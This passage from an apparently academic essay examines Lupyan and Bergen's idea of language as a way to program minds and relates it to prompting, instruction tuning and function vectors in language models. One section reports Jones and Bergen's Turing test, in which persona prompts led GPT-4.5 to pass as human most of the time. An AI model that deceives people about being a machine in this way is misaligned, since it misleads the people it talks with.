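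Lupyan and Zettersten's chapter adds preliminary results from geometry. Participants saw six figures and picked the odd one out, such as a square among rectangles. In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues had found that the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people without conventional words for these relations, tended to find the same problems easy or hard as Americans did. The researchers concluded that basic geometry does not depend on language. Lupyan and Zettersten report that deaf children in China who had lacked normal language for most of childhood solved 50% of the problems, against 75% for children with normal language. Among the deaf children, those with better Chinese sign language scored higher. Such children miss much besides words, including ordinary conversation and explanations at school, so vocabulary alone does not explain the gap. Guessing would give 17%, so they could evidently still do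 a good deal of geometry.

Both sides also cite evidence from aphasia. Lupyan and colleagues point to studies in which people with aphasia did worse on supposedly nonverbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But a stroke can damage more than language, so a poor average score is weak evidence that losing language caused the poor performance. One person who reasons well without language is better evidence that reasoning does not require it.

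Experiments on healthy adults avoid that difficulty. In the geometry task, repeating "a b c" made English speakers less accurate, mainly on problems whose answers are normally easy to name. Explaining their choices aloud made them more accurate, especially on problems whose answers are hard to name. A general distraction would more likely have hurt the hard problems most. It is more likely that these adults were using words to find the relevant feature without being asked to.

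## Lupyan on prompting and instructing language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Because it starts with no language, researchers can use it to study what learning a language contributes. People control these models with prompts, the text they give a model to elicit a response, and a good prompt can start a model on a new task immediately. This looks a lot like programming in the sense Lupyan and Bergen used in 2016. Lupyan has said much about language models since 2023, some of it close to this comparison.

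### From image generators to pattern matching

In *BI 164 Gary Lupyan*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Lupyan described language as a cue or operator for producing a mental state. He was talking about people, and added that they could perhaps reach some of these states without words but often wouldn't. This is almost the same as the 2016 account.

The host suggested that language seems less special now that machines can produce it. Lupyan drew the opposite conclusion, citing image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. He argued that language not only lets users ask for the picture they want but also supplies the categories the generator works with. A fish riding a unicycle has to look different from a horse riding one, and generators often got both right. Lupyan could not see how a network would extract "riding" from images alone, so he thought it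 must come from the captions.

On this view, a prompt can call up "riding" only because earlier training gave the network that category. Lupyan offered an intuition about image generators but no experiment to support it. In their 2025 paper, Lupyan and colleagues describe a suitable test, which would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other material. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding what others think.

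Models had also changed Lupyan's mind about embodiment. He told Brain Inspired that he now considers it less central than he once would have, because models trained only on text learn a surprising amount about how things look and how to move through space. A common objection is that this knowledge comes from writers who have bodies. Lupyan thought the objection was unproductive, since people also learn from what others say. He said models show that language contains this information. He also thinks that people learn much of it from language, and gave blind people's knowledge of the visual world as one example. His view has shifted since 2016, when he and Bergen explained the meaning of words through perception and action.

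He also said that models were limited because they had no goals of their own and only responded to prompts. That was fair in early 2023, but agents have since made it outdated. By late 2026, a person can give a model a goal and leave it to plan the work, run programs, search the web and send email without a new prompt for each step. An agent still usually starts from somebody's instruction, but one sentence can now lead to a long series of actions that the agent has to work out for itself. This is much closer to telling a person to gather coconuts.

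In the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 2* (October 2024), Lupyan mainly used language models as evidence against the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that people are born with knowledge of grammar, since models write grammatical, coherent text without such built-in knowledge. He also said that children must spend years learning language before it is of much use to them.

The 2025 paper with Gentry and Zettersten comes closest to the old idea of language as a control system, but only in a remark about history. AI researchers long wanted machines that understood language, partly so that people could control them by speaking to them. Lupyan and colleagues suspect that language helps make a machine intelligent, whereas this tradition treated language as a problem for an intelligent machine to solve. They add in a footnote that, to do many of the things people ask of it,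 a model must be trained on a relatively small number of worked examples as well as on predicting text. These examples illustrate, for instance, what it means to summarize a document, and they help only if the model has already learned enough by predicting text.

A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions and good responses. In a December 2025 commentary, *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) reports informal tests in which GPT-5, a tuned model, wrote meaningless but grammatical sentences as well as adults did. One sentence in the test was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". In preliminary tests, base models could produce implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to produce ungrammatical or meaningless ones. The ability seemed to appear after tuning on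 even a small set of about 15,000 instructions and responses, none of which involved judging grammar. Lupyan finds this intriguing because base models know so much about language and the world but "make lousy conversationalists". He notes that the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, its tuned version.

In January 2026, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reported in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that models can make sense of text in which random strings replace most or all of the content words. A model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Lupyan and Bergen had called grammar a recipe for combining the meanings of words. Here, grammar and the surrounding text also helped a model guess the words that had been replaced.

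Lupyan does not compare prompting a model to programming a person in these interviews from 2023 and 2024, in the paper with Gentry and Zettersten, or in the commentary. None of them mentions the 2016 paper either. The notes to his March 2026 appearance on the podcast Many Minds list the role of bodily experience, blindness and the amount of text that models need among the topics, but not instructing models.

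### Is learning a language enough?

The comparison is still worth testing. A model slowly learns to predict text by correcting its errors over an enormous amount of writing, much as a child's vocabulary shapes her concepts over years. A prompt works immediately, without changing the network's connections. Learning to predict text therefore corresponds to the slow timescale in the 2016 paper, and prompting to the fast one.

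Lupyan and colleagues warn against overly strict analogies between people and language models, since models see vastly more language than any person does. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a 2025 symposium by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott adds that the same task may measure different things in a person and a model.

Base models are the hardest case for the comparison between people and language models. Lupyan and Bergen hold that people are programmable because they learn and use language, but a base model has learned a language and still follows instructions poorly. If the same is true of people, learning a language is not enough to make someone programmable.

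A defender of the 2016 paper could emphasize the word "use". Children do not learn language by prediction alone. From the start they hear requests such as "give me the cup", act on them, and see how people react. A base model only has to continue a sentence, and instruction tuning may supply the practice it has missed. Strikingly little practice seems to be needed, and it carries over to kinds of request that were not in the examples. On this reading, language provides most of what is needed to follow an instruction, and some experience of acting on instructions provides the rest. This claim is more modest than Lupyan and Bergen's but similar in spirit.

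Lupyan's own finding only weakly supports any of this. He gives no figures for the base models, and he interprets the result differently, as a sign that tuning lets a model separate meaning from grammar. The base models' success with cats that bark slightly favours his interpretation, since it suggests that they could act on some requests. A more mundane explanation is that text prediction rewards a network for likely sentences, so gibberish may be the hardest output to get from it.

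### Showing a model and telling it

Base models do much better when the prompt contains examples. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris and then ends with Egypt, a capable base model can continue with Cairo. This is not training in Lupyan and Bergen's sense, because the network doesn't change and nobody rewards or corrects it. It is not quite programming either, because nobody has told the model what to do. The nearest human equivalent is watching a demonstration, which Lupyan and Bergen regarded as a poor substitute for being told, but base models can use examples before they can follow instructions.

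Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether an instruction and a set of examples put a model into the same internal state. They presented about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in both forms. They then studied the models' attention heads, the hundreds of components in each model that carry information from one part of a text to another.

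For each head, the team calculated its average activity, *ā*, over prompts for a task that the model got right. They then gave the model an uninformative prompt. In the case of examples, they shuffled the answers, so that Japan might go with Paris. In the case of instructions, they substituted unrelated text or an instruction for some other task. Finally, they replaced the head's activity with *ā* and measured how much more probable the correct answer became:

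effect of a head = P(correct answer | uninformative prompt, head set to *ā*) − P(correct answer | uninformative prompt)

They picked the 20 heads with the largest effects and added up their averages to get a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task rather than any particular answer. When the team added the vector from an instruction to a model's activity while it processed a question with no instruction or examples, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. A function vector is a rough counterpart of a task set because it steers the response to whatever question comes next.

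Instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. The top 20 for each had only 7 in common in the smaller Llama models the team concentrated on, and only 4 in the larger ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well. Instructions and examples seem to put a model into partly different states that can lead to the same answer. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common state. They also used fairly small models and easy tasks, so the result may not extend to the long assignments people now give to agents.

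Their results in base models bear more directly on the 2016 argument. Vectors from instructions were generally less effective there than in tuned models. But when the team added a tuned model's vector to the base version of the same model, accuracy in three base models came close to what the vector achieved in the tuned version. The base versions of the newer Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing. The three that improved could evidently do many of the tasks already, but they seem to have lacked a reliable way to get from the words of an instruction to the state in which they could do them.

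The team looked for the source of that route in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Instruction vectors became more effective after the model learned from worked examples, and again after it learned which of two responses people prefer. A final stage of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) made little difference. So fairly ordinary training makes a model easier to instruct. It is hard to say whether the same is true of children, because nobody can raise a child who hears language for years but never receives a request.

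### Bergen's Turing test

Bergen has studied the effect of prompts more directly than Lupyan has. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, participants held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine. After five minutes they decided which was the person. If the machine were indistinguishable from a human, they would pick it as the person half the time.

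Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 with two prompts. One prompt told the model to adopt a specific human character and style of conversation. With it, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the actual human, and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. The other prompt stated the goal of passing as human but described no persona, and the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1.

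The models were the same in both conditions, so the prompt accounts for the difference. This is a very strong demonstration that words alone can change how a system behaves, without any trial and error on its part. Lupyan cites the study in his commentary as evidence that models use language proficiently, but he does not mention that passing the test depended on the prompt.

The lower figures fit the 2016 paper less well. Lupyan and Bergen's coconut picker can work out much of the rest once told the goal. GPT-4.5 was given the goal in both conditions but did badly unless it was also told how to behave. Bergen made a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, saying that models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

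The contrast with people is less sharp than it looks. The models had to pass as a different kind of creature, while the human players in the experiment only had to be themselves. Most people would probably want some coaching before trying to pass as a native of a town they had never visited. Jones and Bergen also consider whether the credit belongs to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt, and they regard the ease of prompting a model as part of its flexibility. The same could be said of a person who does well after good instructions. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and an agent that can plan a long task may need less help choosing a persona.

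### When writing out the steps makes things worse

Lupyan and Bergen thought that people also program themselves by talking to themselves. Language models can do something similar by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Lupyan and colleagues compare this to inner speech and note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all.

The psychologist Tom Griffiths discussed the exceptions at the 2025 symposium. He described using research on people to find tasks on which a model does worse when asked to write out its reasoning. The study he cited, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, concerns tasks on which deliberate thinking makes people do worse too. These failures therefore don't count against comparing models with people, but they do limit what either can gain from self-instruction, even in a language they know perfectly well.

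Lupyan had suggested one reason why words might not help a person think. He said on Brain Inspired that language deals mainly in categories, so it is poor at conveying what distinguishes one face from another. A speaker can usually do no better than name somebody the listener knows and add that the face is older or friendlier.
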